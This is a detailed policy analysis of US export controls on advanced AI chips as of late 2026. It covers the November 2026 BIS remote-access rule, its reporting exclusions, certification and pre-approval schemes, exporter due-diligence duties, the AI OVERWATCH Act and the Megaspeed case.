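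U.S. officials appear to have become suspicious of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that denies smuggling chips to China, long before NVIDIA, one of its main suppliers, stopped selling to it. Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of NVIDIA chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity, according to a government statement described in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after Commerce asked for its sales records.

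Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict NVIDIA's exports to Megaspeed, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Suspicions about a customer are of limited use if nobody acts on them, and a seller has a financial reason to keep selling.

### The case for tighter controls

Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, has taken the opposite side from its suppliers. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) urged the government to keep and strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule. Anthropic argued that more computing power makes AI more capable, that more capable AI will have military uses, and that Chinese companies cannot yet make enough good chips. It calculated that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed half as much computation per watt as NVIDIA's GB200. The shortage of Chinese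 chips is a business opportunity for sellers, but Anthropic expected very powerful AI by 2027 and argued that even a few years' advantage could therefore matter a great deal.

One piece of Anthropic's evidence that export controls work is weaker than it looks. Anthropic cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that since late 2021 the computing power used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year at American labs and threefold at Chinese ones. But the slowdown in China began almost a year before the first AI chip controls, which came in October 2022, so something else must have contributed.

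Anthropic also has a commercial interest. It buys computing power and does not sell chips, so it loses no chip sales to export controls, while the controls hold back rivals such as DeepSeek, which Anthropic discusses at length. NVIDIA has the opposite interest, and a larger one in the short term. We cannot tell from either company's motive whether its argument is right.

Some supporters of tighter controls also want reporting. In early 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended reporting requirements to show which Chinese companies were using cloud access, followed by limited controls on it. At the time, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought that too few Chinese companies wanted remote access to controlled chips to make restricting it worthwhile. That view now looks wrong. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access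 to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress has been moving toward more review before shipment. As introduced in the House, the AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain chip licenses for China and other countries of concern. Congress could then block a license by passing a joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Blocking a license would be hard, because a president who favored the sale could veto the resolution. The notice might matter more, since lawmakers would learn of sales while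 they could still object.

The Senate added the bill to its version of the annual defense act in July. By September NVIDIA and AMD were pressing the White House and the Commerce Department to remove or soften it, according to Politico reporting that Mills summarizes. They argued that broad restrictions would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. In 2025 NVIDIA had successfully opposed a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority access to advanced chips. ITI opposed that bill partly because it would add to BIS's workload, a concern that also applies to AI OVERWATCH.

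The politics changed in November 2026, when NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies the spying allegation, and Huang says he never believed it. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House had by then contributed language on overseas data centers to the bill without endorsing it. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed agreed on December 3 to include the bill in the final defense package. The bill now also aims to block sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defense act every year for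 more than half a century.

That week NVIDIA announced that it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to run software that can track its chips' location for government audits. An industry group that includes NVIDIA had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Such audits could help the government find chips that have already been diverted, but AI OVERWATCH depends on licensing. If exporters could ship first and report later, Congress would have no pending approval to block.

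## Reports in place of licenses under the November 2026 rule

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 already lets some exporters of AI chips ship first and report afterwards. But most of the rule adds licensing requirements, and both of its reports replace licenses that BIS did not previously require. An American cloud company in Malaysia therefore faces no fewer restrictions than it did in October. It avoids waiting for a new license, but its supplier has to file a report.

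### Two new license requirements

A seller now needs a license to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. The requirement also covers transfers within each country, so a distributor in Kuala Lumpur needs a license to transfer chips to a data center in the same city. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

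Officials decide these applications case by case. According to Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026), they consider US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's own export controls are, and how well its government coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian buyer's chances therefore depend partly on how the Malaysian government handles export controls and works with BIS.

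The other requirement limits remote access. It applies when a seller knows that its chips are going to a data center outside the United States that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), five racks of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system are enough to exceed the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice this limit in computing power each year without a license. BIS reviews these applications case by case too, and sellers cannot use license exceptions.

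Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule is unclear on whether a data center must add together the computing power of its Chinese customers. If two unrelated Beijing firms rent 500 H100s each, each has about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit, but together they have 15.8 million, which is well over it.

The requirement still applies after the chips arrive. If a data center later starts renting above the limit to such companies, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country. Whoever has the chips then needs a license, even if they had no part in the original sale. A seller that ships without a license must warn the buyer about this.

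Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days to get a license. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at February 17, 2027, and stresses that a pending application is not enough. BIS may take at least 90 days to decide, so a data center that applied on the first day could still miss the deadline.

The deadline applies to data centers that provide a "significant volume" of computing power, a term the rule does not define. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that the term probably includes anything above 12 million TPP.

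### Monthly reports on American recipients

The license requirement for the five countries does not apply if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the supplier reports to BIS under section 743.10 of the EAR. Morrison Foerster explains that whoever makes the transaction must file the report, whether that is the exporter, the reexporter, or the company that transfers the chips within the country. An American cloud company that only receives the chips does not have to file one.

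National Law Review lists what the supplier must report:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock number and detailed classification
- its TPP
- the quantity and the date of the transaction

The report is due by the first business day of the following month. A seller that ships on January 5, 2027 has until February 1, so BIS may not learn of the sale until almost four weeks after the chips have left. A seller that ships on Friday, January 29 has the same deadline, so the delay is at most a weekend. Reports on sales in the rule's first 12 days were due on December 1, 2026.

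The seller does not need an answer from BIS before or after it ships. BIS could use the reports to choose which data centers to visit or to count the chips in each country. The shipments would be lawful even if BIS never read the reports.

The exclusion applies only if the seller meets the reporting requirements, so on a strict reading a seller that fails to report has exported without a required license. The same is true if a report names an American parent that the buyer does not have, because the sale never qualified for the exclusion. Reporting a false quantity would not necessarily undo the exclusion, but the EAR separately prohibit false statements to BIS.

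BIS may have trouble noticing a missing report, since it would also receive nothing if there had been no sale. Export declarations to US customs could expose some unreported sales. But Taiwanese factories make many of these chips, and a seller can ship them to Malaysia without sending them through the United States.

### Reports on recommender systems

The data center requirement excludes "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives online retailers and social media companies as examples and argues that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". A Chinese retailer could rent several thousand chips in Frankfurt to run such a system without triggering the new license requirement.

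For a new shipment, the seller must still report the arrangement to BIS. If a data center starts using chips it already owns or holds in this way, it is making the transfer, so the duty appears to fall on the data center. Holland & Knight describes an online report with contents set by section 744.24(b)(2). A&O Shearman also describes a duty to submit information and mentions no approval by BIS. Without the report, the exclusion does not apply and the transaction needs a license.

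The exclusion covers only systems designed and used exclusively for recommendations, and A&O Shearman notes that they cannot generate text, images, audio, video or software. A shopping app that writes a sentence explaining why it suggested a coat would therefore not qualify. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) treats any system that incorporates a generative model as outside the exclusion. The two readings could give different results for a system that uses a language model to interpret product descriptions but shows the shopper only a ranked list.

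The obvious weakness is that the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model overnight. The rule forbids this without a license, but a report describes only the use the customer has promised, so BIS would need some other way to find out that the customer had broken the promise. A company's headquarters rarely change and are easier to check than its workload, which can change within the hour.

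The exclusion may also help fewer companies than it appears to, because it removes only the new data center requirement. Unless BIS extends it to the older control on supplying chips "for" a Chinese company, a Chinese retailer that rents more than half of a data center to run its recommendations would still trigger a license requirement.

### One order, three customers

Suppose a seller has an order for 2,000 H100s, about 31.7 million TPP in total, for a data center in Malaysia.

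| Customer | What the seller needs | When BIS learns of the sale |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud company with no Chinese customers | A monthly report | By the first business day of the next month |
| Malaysian company | A license, because of the destination | Before shipment |
| American cloud company that will rent 800 of the chips to a Beijing firm | A license, because of the Beijing firm | Before shipment, if the seller knows about the Beijing firm |

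The seller can ship at once if the buyer is the American company or its Malaysian subsidiary, because the buyer's ultimate parent is what matters. For a sale to the Malaysian company, the seller has to wait for a decision and may be refused.

The Beijing firm's 800 chips are just over the limit. WilmerHale notes that the rule has no exception for data centers that American companies operate, so the cloud company's American headquarters does not exempt it. But if the cloud company signs the Beijing firm as a customer six months after delivery, the seller will already have filed an accurate monthly report that does not mention the firm. The cloud company then has to apply for the license itself before it starts the service.

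Both reports can also apply to the same order. If the Beijing firm used its 800 chips only to recommend videos, one report would replace the license for the destination and the other would replace the one for the data center. The firm would use only 40% of the computing power, so the older control would not apply on that ground either, and no official would have to rule on any part of the order.

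The cloud company could also install all 2,000 chips in Virginia and rent them to the Beijing firm. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* points out that the rule does not cover this, because chips in an American data center have not been exported.

### What BIS learns from the reports

Monthly reports give BIS a record of completed sales. A license shows only that a seller may ship, and many of the H200 licenses for China went unused for months. BIS can use the monthly reports to count the chips American companies have bought for each of the five countries.

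Investigators will have a harder time tracing a particular chip. National Law Review's list of reported information does not include serial numbers, so if they found a smuggled H100 in Shenzhen, they could not match it to a sale from the report alone.

It is also uncertain whether cloud customers count as "additional end users". Elsewhere in the rule, BIS calls a company that rents computing power a "remote end user", which suggests they might. Even if they do count, a seller can name only the customers it knows about at the time, and the data center may replace them a month later.

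The reports go to BIS, not to the country that receives the chips. On December 1, the day the first reports were due, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the United States for a list of the companies importing NVIDIA's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. His government wants the names so it can register the equipment and monitor whether anyone ships it elsewhere.

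BIS should soon have many of those names, at least for American recipients. It has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export controls. If BIS expects Malaysia to police these chips, it makes little sense to keep the names from Malaysian customs.

### Why headquarters decides who can report

The headquarters test favors buyers the government can reach if something goes wrong. That is a better argument for the test than chip security, because the location of a company's headquarters is a poor guide to how carefully it guards its chips. American officials can demand records from an American parent, question its executives and fine it without help from a foreign government. Doing the same to a company in Jakarta is much harder. In ordinary cases, sellers can also check a buyer's headquarters fairly easily.

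But the test is crude, because a new American start-up can receive 2,000 chips in Thailand without a license while a large German company with a long record of compliance has to wait for one. Local cloud companies must also compete with American rivals that may get their chips months earlier.

The wording could also cause trouble. As National Law Review describes it, the exclusion applies when the ultimate consignee "or" the end user is American. Read literally, that would let a seller send chips without a license to an American-owned recipient for a local company to use. BIS might well reject that reading. An official reviewing a license application would settle the question before the chips left, but under the exclusion the seller has to decide and risks being wrong.

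Even American companies may not keep this treatment for long. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the president has commented on possibly restricting their data centers abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

### Can BIS regulate remote access?

BIS's authority over remote access to chips is much less certain than its authority to require a license to ship them to Malaysia, which few would dispute. The old advice that renting out computing power fell outside the EAR dates from January 2009, and BIS reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

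BIS backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its authority. The bill has some bipartisan support but has not become law, according to WilmerHale. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

This history is awkward for BIS, which has now claimed much of the power it wanted Congress to grant. BIS may already have had the power, since agencies sometimes support a bill just to remove doubt. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing existing controls on physical shipments.

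That argument is strongest for new sales. When a seller ships chips to a data center it knows will serve a Beijing firm, BIS is licensing the export of an item because of its intended use, as it already does for military uses. The argument is weaker when the chips are already in place and the data center takes on a new Chinese customer, because BIS then has to argue that a change in who logs in is a transfer. It has some basis for this, since the EAR define a transfer within a country as a change in end use or end user.

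BIS's case for requiring a license is weakest for data centers that served Chinese companies before the rule and want to continue. No items have moved, and the customer and the use are the same. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licenses would lift. The threatened consequence is "future export restrictions". BIS could impose those by refusing the data center's next order, whether or not it can regulate the existing service.

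A court may not settle the matter soon, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS from the usual procedure for challenging an agency's rule. A company might have to argue that BIS acted entirely outside its powers, or wait to contest a penalty. If a court found that BIS could not regulate remote access at all, the recommender reports would serve no purpose, because there would be no license for them to replace. The monthly reports would remain, since they depend on BIS's power over physical shipments.

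## Notices, certifications and pre-approved customers

BIS gets the monthly reports after the chips have shipped. It has also tried several arrangements that involve it earlier or require someone to certify the facts before a shipment. Only about half of them remain in effect. Two license exceptions in the AI Diffusion Rule never came into use, and BIS withdrew another arrangement while it was still a draft.

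### A notice and a 25-day wait

The Notified Advanced Computing exception covers lower-tier chips and chips with top-tier performance that are not meant for data centers, such as those in the most powerful gaming cards. To send them to Country Group D:5 or Macau, or to a company headquartered there, the seller files a notice on BIS's licensing portal. The notice includes the chip's TPP and performance density, along with a datasheet or similar evidence of the chip's purpose, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).

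BIS has 25 calendar days from registering the notice to tell the seller to apply for a license instead. If it hasn't contacted the seller by the 25th day, its online tracking system shows whether the seller may use the exception. Permission comes with a confirmation number for the seller's export declaration, so the seller can't treat silence as consent.

A lapse in government funding pauses the review period for a notice, and so does a catastrophe or a computer failure that lasts several days. A notice filed just before the 43-day shutdown of late 2025 could therefore have taken about 68 days, longer than the average license application that year.

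Several agencies review the notices. According to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), they ask whether the buyer has military or intelligence ties, whether the chip exceeds 2,800 TPP or 1,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and whether the buyer will use it in a workstation or combine it with others in a data center. BIS expected these criteria to let it clear more notices within the first 25 days. It has since rescinded the rule that contained them, but reviewers may well still ask these questions because they are obvious ones.

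As in a license review, BIS can stop the sale and draw on what other departments know about the buyer. It has less time to check the buyer in person, because a pre-license check does not pause the review period. Officials who wanted such a check would probably have to demand a license application. One notice can cover many shipments of the same chips to the same customer, and the quantities can be estimates of future sales, as long as the seller has a purchase order for each shipment and stays within the stated totals.

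The companion exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, requires no notice. It is mainly for sales to Country Groups D:1 and D:4, but it also covers transfers inside China. A distributor in Shenzhen that receives gaming cards after a 25-day review can pass them to another Chinese company without telling BIS, unless an end-use control applies, such as the one on military uses. The review therefore covers the first recipient, who may not be the end user.

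Both exceptions appear to still be in force. Neither is on Holland & Knight's list of the exceptions that the November 2026 rule removed.

### Certificates from the buyer

The AI Diffusion Rule waived its worldwide license requirement for some buyers who signed a certificate. One exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, was for companies based in the United States and 18 places that BIS considered low-risk, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. The company that would own the chips had to certify, once, that without BIS's permission it would not:

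- pass them to anyone based outside that group
- supply them for a prohibited use or user
- rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model as advanced as those the rule controlled

The seller had to obtain the certificate before shipping. It had to send a copy to BIS only if the buyer's cumulative purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 15,800 H100s. A French company could have bought 10,000 H100s, and the seller would have kept the certificate in its files without sending BIS a copy.

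The other exception, Low Processing Performance, was for small orders. A buyer almost anywhere outside Country Group D:5 and Macau could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, about 1,680 H100s, unless it was a subsidiary of a company based in one of those places. The buyer had to purchase directly from the exporter, not through a distributor, and certify that its total purchases from all sellers would stay under the limit. The seller had 30 days from shipment to forward the certificate to BIS.

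The weak point was tracking a buyer's total purchases across sellers. A seller with an order for 1,000 H100s could not tell whether a competitor had already shipped another 1,000 to the same buyer. BIS could have added up the certificates, but only after the chips had shipped. A dishonest buyer might also have ordered through several companies, each of which could truthfully certify its own purchases, unless BIS had treated them as a single buyer.

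Nobody found out how well these measures would have worked. Exporters had to comply from May 15, 2025, but on May 13 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, which left companies to make what the law firm Pillsbury calls "risk-based decisions".

In the meantime, BIS enforced the worldwide license requirement only for restricted country groups and for companies based in Country Group D:5 or Macau, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The French company therefore needed no license and signed no certificate. For most American allies, self-certification would have been stricter than the rule BIS enforced, although it usually looks looser than licensing.

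### Certificates that support a license

President Trump announced in December 2025 that H200s could go to "approved customers" in China, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Under the policy that followed in January, officials still decide each application, regardless of what the exporter certifies.

The most unusual requirement is the laboratory test. The exporter chooses the laboratory, which must have no stake in the sale apart from its fee. The laboratory picks its own sample from each batch and checks that the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed do not exceed the figures in the application. The exporter sends the result to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before shipping. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters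 that used it then lose case-by-case review until they find another.

This is a real improvement on taking the exporter's word, but it applies to the chips' performance, which few critics of the H200 sales suspected NVIDIA of misstating. The critics worried mainly about the buyers, whose answers about their security and customers no independent body has to check. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it finds appropriate, without specifying how often it will check or which parts.

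The promise not to delay American orders extends to orders the exporter has not yet received, and an American company whose chips arrived a month late would struggle to prove that a Chinese order was the cause.

Still, a doubtful certificate does less harm here than it would have under the AI Diffusion Rule's exceptions, because officials can question it before the chips ship.

### Approving the customer once

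In October 2024 BIS opened its validated end user program to data centers in places where AI chip exports required a license, except those in Country Group D:5. Three months later the AI Diffusion Rule divided the new status into two types.

Companies from the United States and the 18 low-risk places could apply for universal status. One approval would have let them build data centers almost anywhere. However, they could put no more than a quarter of their computing power outside that group and had to give BIS 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site. Companies from most other countries could apply for national status, with a separate limit for each country where they operated. That limit rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 (roughly 40,000 H100s) to about 5.1 billion in 2027 (roughly 316,000). If one company owned the chips and another ran them, both needed approval.

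BIS wanted data centers to apply for pre-approved status, so it made ordinary licenses unattractive. All the buyers using ordinary licenses in a country would have shared a cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, which BIS could double if the country's government gave security assurances. A single company with national status could have installed more than six times the 790 million in the same country, but it would have had to accept security measures that BIS could verify.

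There is a good case for this design because a data center operator may place dozens of orders, and one thorough review of its owners, security and customers is better than dozens of hurried ones. But the approval can go out of date, and the government's main remedy is to withdraw it. BIS withdrew the approvals of three foreign-owned chip plants in China, effective at the end of 2025, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier.

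Revoking pre-approved status probably works better against chip plants than against data centers. A chip plant needs a steady supply of parts and equipment, so losing its status hurts at once. A data center that has already installed 40,000 chips can keep running them, so the threat matters only if the operator wants to expand or replace its chips, as most do.

### Approving the chip designer

Pre-approval can also apply to whoever vouches for the chip, because a factory's customer can lie about what it has ordered. Contracts may bar the factory from studying the design file, and BIS (2025) notes that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. A customer can also order a modest chip and have a separate packaging company build it into a more powerful product. BIS had warned factories to suspect chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but it found that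 chips with fewer transistors could also reach the top tier.

In January 2025, BIS listed the companies whose word could overcome the presumption that an advanced chip belongs in the top tier. They were 33 approved designers, including NVIDIA, AMD, Apple and Boeing, and 24 approved packaging companies. An approved designer could vouch for its chip's classification, and an approved packaging company could vouch for the number of transistors in the finished product. Several agencies had reviewed each company's compliance record, ownership and trade in chips.

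Designers BIS had not yet vetted could qualify as "authorized" if they were headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 or A:5, which include most US allies, and had no parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. They also had to give the factory information about themselves. The factory screens each designer with a questionnaire and sends BIS the answers every quarter, along with the models and quantities it has sold. If the factory can't explain a "yes" answer, for instance to whether a party seems to be overpaying, it must treat the answer as a warning sign and investigate before going ahead.

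BIS bars companies based in Country Group D:5 or Macau from both lists on the grounds that they may come under heavy pressure to give factories false information. The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to any certificate from someone who wants the chips. Certifying a chip's classification is at least safer than certifying a customer's intentions, because anyone with the finished chip can test whether the classification is right.

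BIS meant "authorized" status to be temporary. From April 13, 2026, a designer would have kept it only if it had applied for full approval, and then for no more than 180 days after applying. Six days before this limit was due to take effect, BIS postponed it to December 31, partly to give itself more time to process applications, according to its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). Pre-approval saves officials from reviewing each order, but they still have to review the companies, and BIS is short of licensing officers to do so.

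The November 2026 rule kept the lists but made them harder to avoid. The South Korean journalist 이 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that BIS had sharply cut back the fast track through approved packaging companies to stop Chinese firms from obtaining chips through paper companies in other countries. When a designer is neither approved nor authorized, the factory now has fewer ways to avoid needing a license. Holland & Knight point out that the rule hurts Israeli designers immediately, because Israel is outside the groups whose companies can be authorized. Israeli designers need full approval, however good their record.

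### The United Arab Emirates list

Four months before it abolished validated status for data centers, BIS built something similar for a single country. Since July 10, 2026, sellers have been able to send advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates without a license if the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list includes:

- the country's government agencies, but not its state-owned companies or contractors
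- the Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The rule doesn't mention a role for the Defense or Energy Departments, although both can review an ordinary license application. That is a weakness, because the rule doesn't limit how many chips a listed company may receive, so one approval can cover far more chips than one license.

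Approval of G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. BIS says they will have to apply again if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define the phrase. It could mean moving their headquarters, setting up an American parent company or selling to American owners. A new parent in Delaware would give US authorities a company to question and fine, but it would not necessarily change who runs the data centers in Abu Dhabi.

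The end-use controls also still apply to companies on the list. If G42 planned to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, its supplier would need a license under the November rule. But the supplier would have to find out about the plan on its own, because no official would review the order. Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati arrangement to serve as a template for other partner countries. If it does, their arrangements would have the same gap.

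### Conditions in place of approval

The draft that BIS withdrew in March 2026 would have relied less on judging the customer. It would have exempted small installations from licensing if the exporter monitored them and the buyer accepted software that prevented the chips from being linked into a larger system.

This condition had one clear advantage over the small-order exception of 2025. A buyer could have evaded a limit that existed only on paper by placing ten small orders under ten names, but the software would still have prevented it from combining the ten groups of chips. The condition addressed the danger that enough chips working together can train a powerful model.

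Much would have depended on whether the software could resist tampering. The buyer would have had the chips in its own building, with plenty of time and a strong motive to tamper with them, and software that the buyer could remove would have been little better than a promise. Monitoring might have caught the tampering, but the exporter would have been watching its own customer, and reporting a violation could have lost it future sales. BIS withdrew the draft before anyone could learn how serious these problems were.

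The table compares the arrangements as of early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who attests | Who checks | Can BIS stop a shipment? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notified Advanced Computing | Exporter | BIS and other agencies, within 25 days | Yes | In force |
| Advanced Computing Authorized | Exporter | Nobody in advance | No | In force |
| Exception for close allies | Buyer | Exporter; BIS receives certificates only for large buyers | No | Never enforced; rescinded |
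| Exception for small orders | Buyer | Exporter; BIS can add up certificates later | No | Never enforced; rescinded |
| January 2026 China policy | Exporter, buyer and laboratory | BIS and other agencies | Yes, by refusing the license | In force |
| Validated end user | Customer | BIS and other agencies, at approval | Only by withdrawing approval | Data center version abolished |
| Approved chip designer | Designer | BIS and other agencies, at approval | Only by removing the designer | In force |
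| Authorized chip designer | Designer | Factory, with quarterly reports to BIS | Only by ending the designer's status | In force, but temporary |
| United Arab Emirates list | Company seeking approval | Commerce, with State and the national security adviser | Only by removing the company | In force; G42 and Core42 expire in April 2027 |
| March 2026 draft | Exporter and buyer | Exporter, by monitoring | No, if the conditions were met | Withdrawn |

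## What an exporter can and cannot learn about its customer

Any system that lets exporters decide for themselves depends on what they know about the buyer. An honest exporter can make every check BIS expects and still supply a front company. At times the rules have also been so unclear that exporters disagreed about what they had to check.

### Knowledge and red flags

Many end-use controls on AI chips apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of a prohibited use or user, which includes awareness that one is highly probable. A seller has knowledge if it ships H100s to a Singaporean buyer despite strong signs that the buyer will send them on to Shenzhen. Refusing to look does not protect the seller, because BIS can infer knowledge from deliberate ignorance. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) calls BIS's growing emphasis on this full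 definition the most important current enforcement trend.

BIS explains the expected checks in a supplement to the EAR. They work roughly like this:

1. The seller looks for "red flags", meaning anything about the order that suggests an improper use, user or destination.
2. If it finds none, it can usually accept what the buyer says without verifying it.
3. If it finds one, it has to ask about it.
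4. If the buyer has a good explanation, the sale can go ahead.
5. If the buyer does not, the seller should drop the sale or give BIS the facts, for example in a license application, and wait.

*BIS's “Know Your Customer” Guidance and Red Flags*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, says that a seller that ships despite an unexplained red flag risks being treated as having had "knowledge". So when an exporter cannot resolve its doubts, the system falls back on licensing. The weakest step is the one that relies on suspicion, because an exporter does not question a buyer that raises none.

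In May 2025 BIS published 11 red flags for advanced chips. They include:

- a customer that first ordered advanced chips after the controls began in October 2022, as WorldECR (2025) reported
- a residential address on an order too large for personal use
- a company with little or no presence online
- an unknown installation address
- a customer that will not say where its ultimate parent is based, which Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* quotes from the list

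These red flags will catch careless smugglers, but a well-funded front company can rent an office and build a website to look legitimate. They also apply to honest buyers, since any data center company founded in 2023 placed its first order after October 2022. The Semiconductor Industry Association said several of the red flags had raised new compliance questions and asked BIS to explain them.

### Asking a data center about its customers

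Under the November 2026 rule, a company selling to a data center outside the United States must now obtain information about the data center's own customer checks, and be able to give it to BIS, to show that it lacks knowledge. This applies even if the seller has seen no red flag. The checks must cover whether anyone in Country Group D:5 or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs", according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*.

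A chipmaker that supplies an operator in Frankfurt therefore has to ask about companies it has never dealt with. It may also have to ask whom those companies train models for, because Holland & Knight explain that the control also covers a customer from an unrestricted country if it trains AI models for a Chinese company. The operator can see who rents its chips, but it may not know who will receive the model.

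Law firms describe the consequences of a refusal differently. Under the rule, a data center's refusal or inability to provide enough information is "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'", unless the seller can resolve the red flag before going ahead.

Holland & Knight and WilmerHale emphasize that the seller will have presumptive knowledge. An article in National Law Review (2026) emphasizes a red flag that the exporter must resolve before proceeding. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) combine the two readings, and this combined reading fits the text best.

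The two readings lead to the same result before shipment, because a seller with an unresolved red flag should not ship without a license. The difference could matter in a later investigation. If refusal is an ordinary red flag, BIS has to argue from all the circumstances that the seller knew. If refusal creates a presumption that the seller knew, the seller needs records showing how it resolved the doubt. It is unclear what would be enough. Without the data center's help, a seller might learn from public records who owns a customer, but it could hardly learn from them how many chips the customer will rent.

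Some honest operators will refuse to name their customers, perhaps because their contracts keep the names confidential. A dishonest operator has no reason to refuse if it can supply a plausible false list. The presumption penalizes operators that refuse, but it does not help a seller detect a false list.

Sellers can protect themselves somewhat by contract. Katten recommends that data centers ban resale and use by restricted companies, and keep the right to audit customers and cut them off. A chip seller could ask for similar rights, but it would have to be willing to use them against a customer that may be about to place another large order.

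### Where the checks fail

| What the exporter needs to know | Usual evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the buyer | Company registers and the buyer's own statement | A spin-off or a nominee shareholder can hide the real owner |
| Who will receive the chips | The purchase order and delivery address | A reseller can pass them on |
| Who will use them | The data center's list of customers | The customers can change after delivery |
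| Whether the documents are true | Invoices, shipping papers and site visits | People can forge papers and stage visits |

Even where better evidence exists, the exporter may not want to find it. A careful check costs money and can lose the exporter a sale, perhaps to a competitor that asks fewer questions. Licensing officials can also be careless, as the empty offices of companies named in NVIDIA's applications suggest, but they do not earn revenue from the chips.

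### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation since 2024, shows how much can depend on a single fact about ownership. It began in 2023 as an offshore spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. 7Road's shareholders include China's central government and several local governments, according to 自由財經's *供應610億輝達晶片給中企白手套現蹤？*, a Taiwanese account of a New York Times investigation. In 2024, Megaspeed committed to buying $2 billion of NVIDIA's chips over the next year, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

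NVIDIA says its compliance team looked into Megaspeed and confirmed that it was wholly owned and operated by a company based outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. If that was right, sellers did not need a license just to ship to Megaspeed in Singapore or Malaysia, because BIS enforced no license requirement for those destinations until November 2026. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, every advanced chip shipped to it required a license. The seller judged who owned Megaspeed, so the government never had an application to review.

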